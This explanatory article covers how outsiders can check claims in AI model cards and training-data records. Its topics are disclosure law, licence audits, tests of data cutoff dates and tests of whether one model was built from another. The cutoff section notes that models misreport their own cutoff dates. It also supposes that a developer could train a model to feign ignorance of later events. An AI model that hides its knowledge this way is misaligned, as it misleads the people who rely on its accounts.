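# Detecting false claims in AI model cards and training data records

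## What model cards and training data records say, and why they are taken on trust

AI developers publish a model card with a model to describe briefly what it is for, how they trained it, how it scored in tests and what it does badly. Many also publish some description of the training data, and since January 2026 a California law has required one from nearly everyone who offers generative AI (systems that produce text, images, video or sound) to the public in the state. Customers use these documents to choose a model. Regulators, courts and researchers use them to judge whether a developer obeyed the law or whether a high test score is meaningful.

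Almost all of these readers take the documents on trust, because they can see only a web page and not the developer's data, code and logs. A developer's statement of fact about its own model is an *attestation*, whether or not the developer signs it or offers evidence for it. A *verifier* is anyone who tries to check an attestation, such as a regulator, auditor, court, customer or researcher.

### The card, the datasheet and the lineage record

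*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, called a model card. The proposal was motivated by fairness. Commercial face recognition systems had made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and these errors were discovered only after companies had deployed the systems. The card is therefore mostly about test results, broken down by group. Its nine sections cover model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

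The model card template requires little information about training data. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that this information "may not be possible to provide in practice", and set the minimum at roughly the distribution of the data over the relevant factors. They also told companies that the model details section did not require them to disclose proprietary training techniques. A card with almost nothing about training can therefore still follow the template. The template has no entry for computing power or for an earlier model used as the starting point, though cards for language models now often include both.

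The datasheet for a dataset was meant to accompany the model card. Timnit Gebru, who also worked on the model card, proposed it with other researchers in 2018, based on the datasheets that electronics makers supply with components. It describes a collection of data, including who labelled the items, what instructions and pay the labellers received, and how much they agreed with each other.

A lineage record describes where the training data and any starting weights came from and what the developer did to them. (*Weights* are the numbers learned in training that make up the model.) The record might be an automatic software log, a spreadsheet, or two sentences in the model card.

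Here is a model card for an invented language model, with only the entries a verifier would care about. A token is a word or part of a word, and a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

| Entry | Text on the card |
|---|---|
| Model | Tern-7B, 7 billion weights |
| Starting model | None; training began from random weights |
| Training data | 2 trillion tokens of public web pages, licensed books and public code, collected up to June 2025 |
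| Data processing | We removed duplicates, personal information and known test questions |
| Training compute | 8.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Test score | 78% on a public set of 1,000 school mathematics problems |
| Limits | English only; may produce false statements |

Someone who uses Tern-7B for a week will learn a lot about the last line, something about the mathematics, and almost nothing about the rest.

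### Mistake, omission, vagueness, falsification

Suppose the 78% is too high because the model's training data included some of the 1,000 problems. (The presence of test questions or answers in training data is called *contamination*.) The card has a line about removing test questions, so how did these problems end up in the training data?

The developer may have made an honest mistake by running a filter that looked only for exact copies and missed problems that some website had reworded. Or the filter may have worked, but a month later the team bought a collection of worked solutions from a tutoring company and omitted it from the card. The line may also be vague but arguably true, if "known" refers only to the handful of questions the developer already knew about and it did not look for more. Or the line may be a falsification, typed because customers expect to see it when nobody had run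 any filter.

The card is worded identically in all four cases. The cases differ in what the developer knew and did, and the evidence for that is in code, logs and emails that outsiders do not have. A test on the model can show at most that it behaves as if it had seen the problems. Blame, and any penalty for a false statement, depend heavily on which of the four cases occurred, but the model's behaviour alone will rarely be enough to determine that.

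*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether a developer really used the training data it listed from the question of whether it listed everything it used. A verifier can approach the first by testing the listed items, but the second is very difficult to answer without already having some idea of what is missing. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, Meta identified nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as the magazines it had used to train its AI, and a federal judge in California hearing a copyright suit against the company told its lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me". The judge may well be right, but the doubt rests on plausibility, and the list alone can't confirm that anything is missing.

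When a careless developer falsifies a record, the false claim is often easy to catch because it tends to contradict other information. It is harder to catch a *motivated developer*, who knows which checks verifiers use and will spend money and effort to pass them with a false record. A method that works well on honest mistakes may fail completely against a motivated developer.

### What a verifier measures, and with what access

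Training starts from random weights, or from those of an earlier model, and adjusts them a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting its training text. Developers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during training.

*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts a given text. At each token the model assigns a probability to every possible next token; the loss is the average, over the text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came:

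loss = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]

The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave each a probability of one in a hundred. A lower loss means the model predicted the text better. Loss is usually lower on text the model trained on, but it is also lower on text that is easy to predict, so a low loss alone doesn't show that the model trained on the text.

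A *hash* is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one comma in even an enormous dataset changes the hash, so a developer that publishes its dataset's hash before training cannot later swap the dataset unnoticed. But the hash doesn't show whether the dataset contains licensed or pirated books.

Most tests give answers that are only probably right, and two numbers describe how reliable they are. The *false positive rate* is how often a test reports a violation when there was none. *Power* is how often it detects a violation that did occur. Suppose a verifier tests 1,000 cards, 20 of them false, using a test with a false positive rate of 5% and power of 80%. The test will catch about 16 of the 20 false cards. It will also flag about 49 of the 980 honest ones, so roughly three in four flagged cards will belong to honest developers. If the test's power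 were only 10%, it would miss about 18 of the 20 false cards, and passing it would be very weak evidence that a card was honest.

How good these numbers can get depends on how much access the developer gives the verifier. With the access any customer has, the verifier can only send Tern-7B questions and read the replies, sometimes with their probabilities. Access to the weights is much more useful, because the verifier can then compute the loss on any text and compare Tern-7B's numbers with those of other models. Everyone has this access when a developer releases its weights openly.

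The next level is the *training transcript*, meaning the data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints that the developer says produced the model. The verifier can use it to rerun parts of the training and check whether the results match the record. The last level is the hardware. A verifier who can inspect the chips, or get signed reports from them, has evidence of what ran on them that doesn't come from the developer's records. Developers give access to the transcript and the hardware only if they agree to or are compelled to.

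Some attestations lie outside all four levels. As Shen and colleagues point out, nobody can tell by querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the labellers were paid what the developer reported. Inspecting the weights or the chips would not reveal this either.

### What the law makes developers disclose

California's Assembly Bill 2013, passed in September 2024, applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, paid or free, if the release dates from 2022 or later. The developer had to post documentation of its training data on its own website by 1 January 2026, and must do so again before each substantial modification. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws) counts retraining or fine-tuning as such a modification if it materially changes what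 the system does or how well. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. The centre of the duty is a "high-level summary" of the datasets, on twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, for which general ranges will do, with estimates for datasets that keep changing;
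4. the types of data points, which for unlabelled data means their "general characteristics";
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose;
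10. the period of collection, with a notice if collection is still going on;
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether development used synthetic data generation, that is, artificial data made to resemble real data.

The legislature re-enacted the section in 2025 with the same twelve topics, as AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* records. A developer can address several of them with little more than a yes or no. None expressly covers compute, test scores or the model a system was built from, so the developer of Tern-7B would be including those lines on its card by choice.

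An earlier version of the bill was stricter. Shen and colleagues report that after opponents raised concerns about feasibility and trade secrets, committee amendments changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", and later changes let developers give sizes in ranges. OpenAI's posting lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which would describe many large language models. Google posted one brief statement covering services from Ads to YouTube to Gemini, which says that datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". The statute requires developers to say whether they do, and few findings, if any, could prove Google's sentence false. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some information on how it acquired and processed its data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal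 their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) observes that an illustrator wondering about one drawing might learn a dataset's name and collection period from such a summary, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

The European Union's AI Act puts a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models, which serve many different uses. Their summary must cover the types of data and whether any of it is under copyright. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template that providers must fill in and publish on their websites. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began a year later. The common template lets readers compare providers' summaries, whereas California leaves the format to each company. But the European summary only describes the data and gives no access to it. Shen and colleagues rank disclosures from descriptions, through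 "membership access" (the developer answers whether a given document is in the data), to samples and finally the whole dataset. They found no current policy that requires membership access, so a novelist cannot use either law to check whether a particular novel is in the data.

### xAI's challenge

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, objected to publishing even a high-level summary. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI attacks a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and describes datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". It therefore argues that forced disclosure takes its property in violation of the Fifth Amendment. It also argues that California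 is compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that courts should apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. The company further claims that the statute is too vague to follow and that the information would help rivals but not consumers. Popular AI reports xAI's argument that even a partial list of sources could tip rivals off about what to collect.

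California responds in a July 2026 brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), that facts which help people choose between products are "classic commercial speech", which the state may regulate more freely. Its lawyers add that xAI has not named a specific secret it would have to publish.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. In the extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal treats the summaries as probably commercial speech and applies an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The idea that no consumer could use dataset information "strains credulity", Bernal wrote. On vagueness, Bernal observed that a precise list follows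 the phrase "high-level summary", and that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. The law firm Jones Walker explains that Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but rejected the trade secret claim because xAI had not shown what set its datasets apart from its competitors'.

The ruling was fairly guarded and based on an early record. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win its speech claim, and left open whether high-level summaries help consumers much.

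xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a fair question about a list of topics that is expressly open-ended. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the duty to disclose stays in force meanwhile. The appeal concerns temporary relief only. Its reasoning could travel further, though, and legal experts cited in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear for other disclosure statutes. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, has taken California's side; in the brief described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues for a relaxed standard of review where a law helps accurate commercial information to circulate.

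California can defend the law by saying that the summaries are too general to reveal trade secrets, but that generality also makes them nearly impossible for a verifier to test.

### The enforcement gap

Shen and colleagues argue that even if the law survives, there would still be a gap between what disclosure rules require and what anyone enforces, both in getting developers to post a summary and in finding out whether it is true.

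AB 2013 doesn't name an enforcement agency or provide for audits. It would probably be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. By comparison, fines for breaching the AI Act's transparency provisions can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. Private parties can also sue in California, but only if they lost money because of the failure to disclose. A novelist whose book was used for training would have to show harm from the developer's failure to disclose that use, not from the training itself, and could win an injunction or restitution but no penalty. A frank summary also gives copyright and privacy plaintiffs evidence to use against the developer. A developer that weighs this risk against the risk of penalties for nondisclosure may rationally publish a thin summary or none.

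Shen and colleagues rely on a comparison with the American nutrition label, a popular model for AI transparency. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, as did the Department of Agriculture, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained just two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI documentation is harder to check, because buying access to Grok does not let anyone measure what share of its training data was licensed, whereas anyone can pay a laboratory to measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice.

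The analogy is good evidence that agencies run short of capacity, but weaker evidence that AI developers misstate their data. The paper documents thin summaries rather than false ones. Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law. Money would help with missing summaries, which an official can find with a web browser. Posted summaries are harder to check. Shen and colleagues judge that statements as general as AB 2013's ranges and yes-or-no answers cannot be verified from access to the model alone. They recommend that lawmakers stop requiring unverifiable disclosures unless they also build the means to verify them. For facts such as consent and pay, they expect that enforcement may have to start with complaints from data workers, vendors and consumers who know a summary is wrong.

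## Sorting the claims and checking the record against itself

A verifier can start checking a card without access to the model or help from the developer. The first step is to split the card into single claims and write next to each one an observation that would prove it false. Tern-7B's one-line entry on training data contains at least five claims, any one of which could be false while the rest are true: the data comes to 2 trillion tokens, it includes public web pages, it includes books that the developer had licensed, it includes public code, and none of it dates from after June 2025.

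*Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar format for checking whether AI products comply with the EU's AI Act. Each card pairs attributes with values (a yes, a no or a whole number, for instance). Each supplier fills in a card for its own dataset or model, because a developer who builds on someone else's model may know little about that model's training data. A verifier's list should therefore also record who was in a position to know each fact. Someone other than the developer may have written the card. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) found at least four cards that staff of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, had written on behalf of the models' creators.

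### Six kinds of claim

Most claims on a card belong to one of six kinds, and the kind largely determines what access a test needs.

| Kind | Example from Tern-7B's card | What would prove it false | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion ("trained on X") | The data includes licensed books | The complete training data, with no licensed book in it | The model's replies or weights can support the claim; refuting it takes the transcript |
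| Exclusion ("not trained on Y") | The data contains no known test questions | One known test question in the data | Replies or weights can refute the claim; confirming it takes the complete data and proof that it is complete |
| Quantity | 7 billion weights; 2 trillion tokens | A different count | Weights for the number of weights; transcript or hardware for the tokens |
| Ancestry | Training began from random weights | A likeness to an earlier model that chance cannot explain | Weights of both models; replies give weaker evidence |
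| Procedure | We removed duplicates | Logs showing that nobody ran the filter | Transcript |
| Result | 78% on 1,000 mathematics problems | A clearly different score in a rerun under the same conditions | Replies |

Claims about procedure need particular care because readers tend to take them as claims about the outcome. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) searched several open training datasets for copies of Wikipedia articles. They found exact duplicates in RedPajamas, whose makers had removed repeated paragraphs. The makers could truthfully say "We removed duplicates", but a reader who concluded that none remained would have been wrong. The verifier should record "duplicates were removed" and "no duplicates remain" as separate claims.

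### Exclusions and vague claims

Outsiders can test a model for signs that it trained on a particular text. A clear sign supports an inclusion claim and refutes an exclusion claim. Finding no sign proves little, because many of these tests have low power. Outsiders can therefore catch a false exclusion claim but can rarely confirm a true one.

Access to the data may not be enough to verify an exclusion claim. If a fraction f of all documents comes from a pirated book, the chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one from the book is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is one in ten million, a sample of 10,000 documents has a 0.1% chance of exposing the book, and the verifier would need about 30 million documents for a 95% chance. Searching the whole dataset avoids this problem, but only if the developer handed over everything it used, and the claim that it did so is itself an exclusion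 claim.

An honest developer can also get an exclusion wrong. The developers of RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages, excluded every page from wikipedia.org. Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia text in it, because other websites had copied the articles.

These checks can't catch a vague claim, because no observation would contradict it. In the California postings, for example, Google says its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Bhat and colleagues quote a company that tried to avoid bias "by not including demographic data in the model", without defining demographic data, so it is unclear whether a postcode or a first name would count. They found few precise descriptions of the inputs a model can handle. One is in Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that detects people in images. Nvidia gives the image size in pixels and warns of failures when a target is smaller than 10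 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden, which anyone can test with a few photographs.

The verifier can ask the developer to sharpen a vague claim. For Tern-7B's phrase "known test questions", the verifier would ask which sets of questions the filter covered and how close a match had to be. If the developer doesn't answer, the list should show the claim as untestable rather than unrefuted.

### Comparing documents

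Many false claims contradict something else the developer has published or imply an impossible sequence of dates. If Tern-7B's technical paper names a dataset version released in September 2025, either that name or the June 2025 collection date is wrong. The number and size of the layers on the card should match the configuration file, which software reads to load the model. Training code often names datasets, which the verifier can also check against the card. A California posting should give the collection period, the dates of first use and whether the developer bought or licensed data. The verifier can compare these details with the card if the posting covers that specific model rather than the company's whole product range.

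Simple arithmetic also catches errors, in research papers as well as in cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted 32,111 model cards among 74,970 models on Hugging Face and reported the share as 44.2%, but it is 42.8%. Cheng and colleagues date the Wikipedia copy used for OLMo, an open model, to March 2023, while their footnote gives January 2023, from the model's page on Hugging Face. Neither slip suggests bad faith. As the OLMo dates show, comparing documents typically reveals that at least one statement is wrong, but not which one.

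Earlier versions of a record are worth keeping because later ones may omit information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP to train its main model, but no longer disclosed its training compute in 2025.

A motivated developer can make the same comparisons before publishing and change whatever doesn't match, so agreement among documents by the same authors is weak evidence that any of them is true.

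### Licences, and how often they are wrong

A licence states what others may do with a dataset or model. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache-2.0, require little beyond keeping the notices. Others forbid commercial use, or require anything built from the work to carry the same terms ("share-alike").

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Their procedure is worth copying. They collected every licence statement about a dataset from its paper, its code repository and the sites that host it. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators gave to the data rather than to the accompanying code. They identified its type and noted whether it limits commercial use, requires attribution or is share-alike. Where a dataset had several licences,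 they went by the strictest.

The auditors compared their results with the labels on three sites. Between 69% and 72% of entries had no licence, but after the auditors checked the dataset authors' own statements, only about 30% of datasets still lacked one. The labels were too permissive for 29% of the datasets on GitHub (a site for sharing code), 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These rates include blank entries for datasets whose authors had restricted their use, so they overstate how often someone entered a wrong licence. But even among the 462 datasets explicitly labelled on Hugging Face as open to commercial use, the auditors agreed with only 176 labels. They found no data licence for 164 datasets and a restriction to non-commercial or academic use for 122. Some of those restrictions are debatable, since the auditors treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its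 output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. The auditors attributed the errors to people mistaking the licence on the code for a licence on the data.

Licence terms can also be lost when developers build on one another's work. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a licence conflict in 17.5% of 79,667 links from a dataset to a model, and in 35.5% of 362,424 links from a model to an application. The second rate falls to 3.2% when conflicts are judged by the European Commission's table of compatible licences. Most of the difference arises because the table does not cover licences written specially for AI models, which often require applications to pass on their terms.

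*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, traced licences through 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. Of these chains, 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. Permissive licences lasted to the end of the chain 95.1% of the time, compared with less than 7% for every type of licence with stronger obligations. One popular language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is labelled Apache-2.0, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three are share-alike. A few famous datasets heavily influence the percentages because each appears in thousands of chains. The study also tracked only labels, which can't settle the legal question of whether a model must inherit its data's licence.

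A dataset or model may also carry a licence label without including the licence text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 96.5% of datasets and 95.8% of models labelled with permissive licences lacked the full licence text those licences require. A verifier should open the licence file rather than rely on the label.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that licences on Hugging Face drift from restrictive to permissive as new models are derived from existing ones. Because licence errors are so common, a wrong licence on a card is a reason to ask the developer about it, but very weak evidence of deceit.

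### Blank entries

A verifier will often find that a model card has no claim to test. Among the 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues collected in October 2022, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact. Only about a third of the training sections, or roughly a quarter of all cards, described the data; settings such as batch size were more common. More recently, *Don't Trust the Label* reports that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets in the site's standard field.

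Bhat and colleagues read 132 model documents by hand, looking for 22 kinds of information, and found that 18 appeared in fewer than half of the documents. They first tried to judge whether the descriptions were accurate and clear, but their raters disagreed too much, so they recorded only whether the information was present. Most counts of completeness are likewise limited to presence. They also vary with the choice of cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics and compute requirements in over 90% of a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, far above the rate for evaluation in Liang and colleagues' much larger and older collection.

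The largest companies do little better on the entries that matter here. Wan and colleagues scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure. The average was just under 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and a different set of companies, but several companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Training data and compute were among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. The scores measure disclosure, so a company could earn a point with a false statement if nobody noticed.

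### Testing a data cutoff date

A verifier can test the claim "collected up to June 2025" from the model's behaviour. The claim combines an inclusion claim (the data runs up to June 2025) with an exclusion claim (the data includes nothing later). The exclusion claim is unusually easy to refute, because nobody could have written about an event before it happened.

Cheng and colleagues developed a test for verifiers who can see the model's probabilities. They took 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and saved a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each version they computed the model's *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2. They averaged the perplexities for each month, after dropping the most extreme 5%, and rescaled the averages so that the lowest month became 0 and the highest 1:

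relative perplexity = (month's average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

A model's "effective cutoff" is the month whose version of Wikipedia it fits best, as shown by the lowest perplexity. The method worked well on models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest at about that month. For the RedPajamas model, the minimum fell in mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023.

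Because the training data was public, Cheng and colleagues could find out why. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajamas were versions from before 2023. A new web crawl picks up many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia on other sites, and duplicate filters miss copies that differ by a few characters. An honest developer who reads the date off the newest file can therefore publish a cutoff years later than most of what the model learned.

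A verifier who can't see a model's probabilities can ask it about the news. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713. The questions cover events from 2021 to 2025, about seven a week, and their answers could not have been known beforehand, such as the date on which the actor Adan Canto died. The same language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and its grades agreed well with those of two human graders. An algorithm then searched for dates at which the average score shifted abruptly.

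| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Where the scores dropped | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |

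Two drops may mean that the developer trained the model mainly on older data and added a smaller amount of newer data later. In that case, no single date would describe the model well. Asking the model for its cutoff is useless because models can misreport it. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

OpenAI's date is ten months later than the drop, but it could still be true, because the training data could have included a little from 2024 without teaching the model much news. It is much stronger evidence of a false date if a model without web search correctly answers many questions about events after its stated cutoff. That means it was trained on later data, perhaps during fine-tuning. Pęzik and colleagues judged their method partly by its agreement with developers' stated dates, so they have no independent measure of how often it would flag a correct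 date as wrong.

A motivated developer could train a model to respond "I don't know" to questions about anything after the stated date. Pęzik and colleagues count refusals separately because a model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge. The perplexity test doesn't depend on whether the model answers questions, so it should be harder to fool this way, though Cheng and colleagues did not try it against deliberate concealment.

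### Five claims from a 2026 card

The South Korean company Upstage published the weights of *Solar Open 2*, a large language model, in 2026. The model's card is more specific than most, and five of its claims sort as follows.

1. *The model has 250,287,794,944 weights.* This is a quantity claim, and a different count in the published files would refute it. Anyone who downloads them can check it to the last digit. The layer counts on the card also agree with each other: a pattern of four layers, repeated 12 times, gives the stated 48.

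2. *Pre-training used about 12 trillion tokens.* This is also a quantity claim, but the weights don't contain a token count, so a proper check needs the training transcript. The card also gives 2 million hours of processor time, which allows a rough test of plausibility. "About" leaves some room, and the verifier should ask how much.

3. *Upstage carried over 2.3% of the weights from Solar Open 1 and set the rest at random.* This is an ancestry claim with an exclusion inside it, namely that no weights came from any third model. It is also ambiguous. If the 2.3% refers to the old model's 102 billion weights, Upstage reused about 2.3 billion; if it refers to the new model's 250 billion, about 5.8 billion. Comparing the two models' weights is the obvious test, but training has changed the reused weights since, and a checkpoint from the very start would be much better evidence.

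4. *Reusing those weights sped up early training.* This is a procedure claim about cause and effect. It would be false if an otherwise identical model that started from entirely random weights had improved just as fast. The card gives no figures from such a comparison, and running one would be expensive for an outsider.

5. *The model scored 86.8 on Ko-GDPval.* This is a result claim, and a rerun with a clearly different score would refute it. But Upstage marks Ko-GDPval as an in-house test, so a verifier would need its questions and grading rules. The score of 70.4 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, is easier to check for anyone with the hardware to run the model.

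The card names no training dataset. It also gives no cutoff date, so a verifier could estimate one by asking the model about the news but couldn't check the estimate against the card. The verifier could next check the technical report that Upstage links from the card and any training data summary Upstage has posted to comply with the law.

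## Testing whether a model was built from another model

The developer states on Tern-7B's card that training began from random weights, which developers usually call "trained from scratch". Developers may be tempted to fake this claim because training a large model can cost millions of dollars, whereas anyone can download an open model, fine-tune it and rename it.

Saying that a model was trained "from scratch" means that it wasn't built from any earlier model. A verifier can test this claim against only one suspected parent at a time, so a negative result rules out only that parent. The model may still have been built from another one, possibly one that was never published.

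### Why ancestry leaves traces

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units with their own weights. When the starting weights are random, chance largely determines what each unit ends up doing. If two teams train the same design on the same data from different random weights, unit 17 of one model is no more similar to unit 17 of the other than to any of the other model's units. A team that starts from someone else's finished model begins with an exact copy of unit 17, and fine-tuning usually changes it only slightly.

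In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's random starting weights alone leave a mark that persists through long training. They also warn that most earlier studies tested fine-tuned models, whose ancestry is considerably easier to detect, so good results in those studies may give false assurance about harder cases.

### The Solar Open 100B dispute

Solar Open 100B is the predecessor of Solar Open 2, the Upstage model whose card contains the five claims above. Upstage developed the earlier model for a South Korean government programme to build domestic AI models. According to the news site KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry judges originality by evidence such as random starting weights and a complete record of training. A model that reuses any pre-trained weights does not count as "from scratch".

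The dispute of January 2026 began when Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean company Sionic AI, published an analysis suggesting that Upstage had fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko's evidence was the normalisation weights. Each layer of a model rescales the numbers passing through it to a standard size and then multiplies each by a learned weight. Solar and GLM both have 4,096 of these weights in a set. Ko compared the sets by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers (vectors) point in the same direction:

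cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. KoreaTechDesk reports Ko's figure as 96.8%. Sionic AI's follow-up, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, gives the original figure as 0.99 and the average over matching layers as 0.95.

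These figures look damning, but normalisation weights start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so in almost any two models they point in roughly the same direction. Take two short vectors whose ups and downs have nothing to do with each other:

a = (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6)
b = (0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2)

Their cosine is 2.00 / (1.02 × 2.04), or 0.96. Now subtract each vector's mean, which is 0.5 for a and 1.0 for b:

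a − 0.5 = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1)
b − 1.0 = (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2)

The products of the paired entries are 0.02, −0.02, −0.02 and 0.02. They add up to zero, so the cosine is now zero. The cosine after subtracting the means is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. More generally, if two vectors are uncorrelated and have positive means, their raw cosine is

1 / √((1 + u²)(1 + v²))

where u and v are each vector's standard deviation divided by its mean. In the example both are 0.2. The smaller the spread, the closer the cosine gets to 1, whether or not the models are related.

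Sionic AI recalculated its comparison this way and added two models with known histories. INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE is unrelated to either model in the original comparison.

| Pair | Raw cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |

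Microsoft's model looks more like a copy of GLM than Solar does when judged by raw cosine. Comparing mismatched layers also showed that raw cosine is a poor test of copying, because Solar's layers had an average cosine of 0.94 with GLM layers at other depths, almost as high as with the matching ones. Sionic AI also checked whether INTELLECT-3 had a perfect score only because its developer froze these weights, and found that fine-tuning had changed over 90% of them in the first three layers, though by tiny amounts.

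Sionic AI revised its conclusion and added that normalisation weights alone can neither prove nor rule out that Solar was built from GLM. A correlation near zero doesn't prove that Solar is independent, because a developer could copy GLM and reorder its internal coordinates consistently throughout without changing the model's answers. In the example, reordering a to (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6) gives a vector with zero correlation with the original a.

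Upstage presented better evidence at a public session in Seoul on 2 January, where its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs, checkpoints and loss curves. The loss started high and fell gradually, as expected when training starts from random weights, whereas a fine-tuned copy would normally start with a low loss. This evidence depends on the logs being genuine, which a verifier can check by rerunning parts of the training.

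KoreaTechDesk also reports Upstage's statement that only 0.0004% of Solar's weights matched GLM's. That figure is probably the share of Solar's weights that Ko's accusation concerned, rather than the share that matched. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 48 layers, a width of 4,096 and 102.6 billion weights. Two sets of normalisation weights per layer come to 393,216 weights, or 0.0004% of the total. A count of identical weights would be weak evidence anyway, since fine-tuning can change nearly every weight slightly.

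The same report acknowledges that the designs are similar. Upstage kept the arrangement of Solar's "experts" (parallel blocks, of which the model uses only a few for each token) close to that of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A developer can borrow a published design and still train a model from scratch, because the weights still have to be learned.

The ministry scheduled another round of verification before its mid-January evaluation. Ko's original argument, however, did not survive his own company's recalculation.

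### The Pangu Pro MoE accusation

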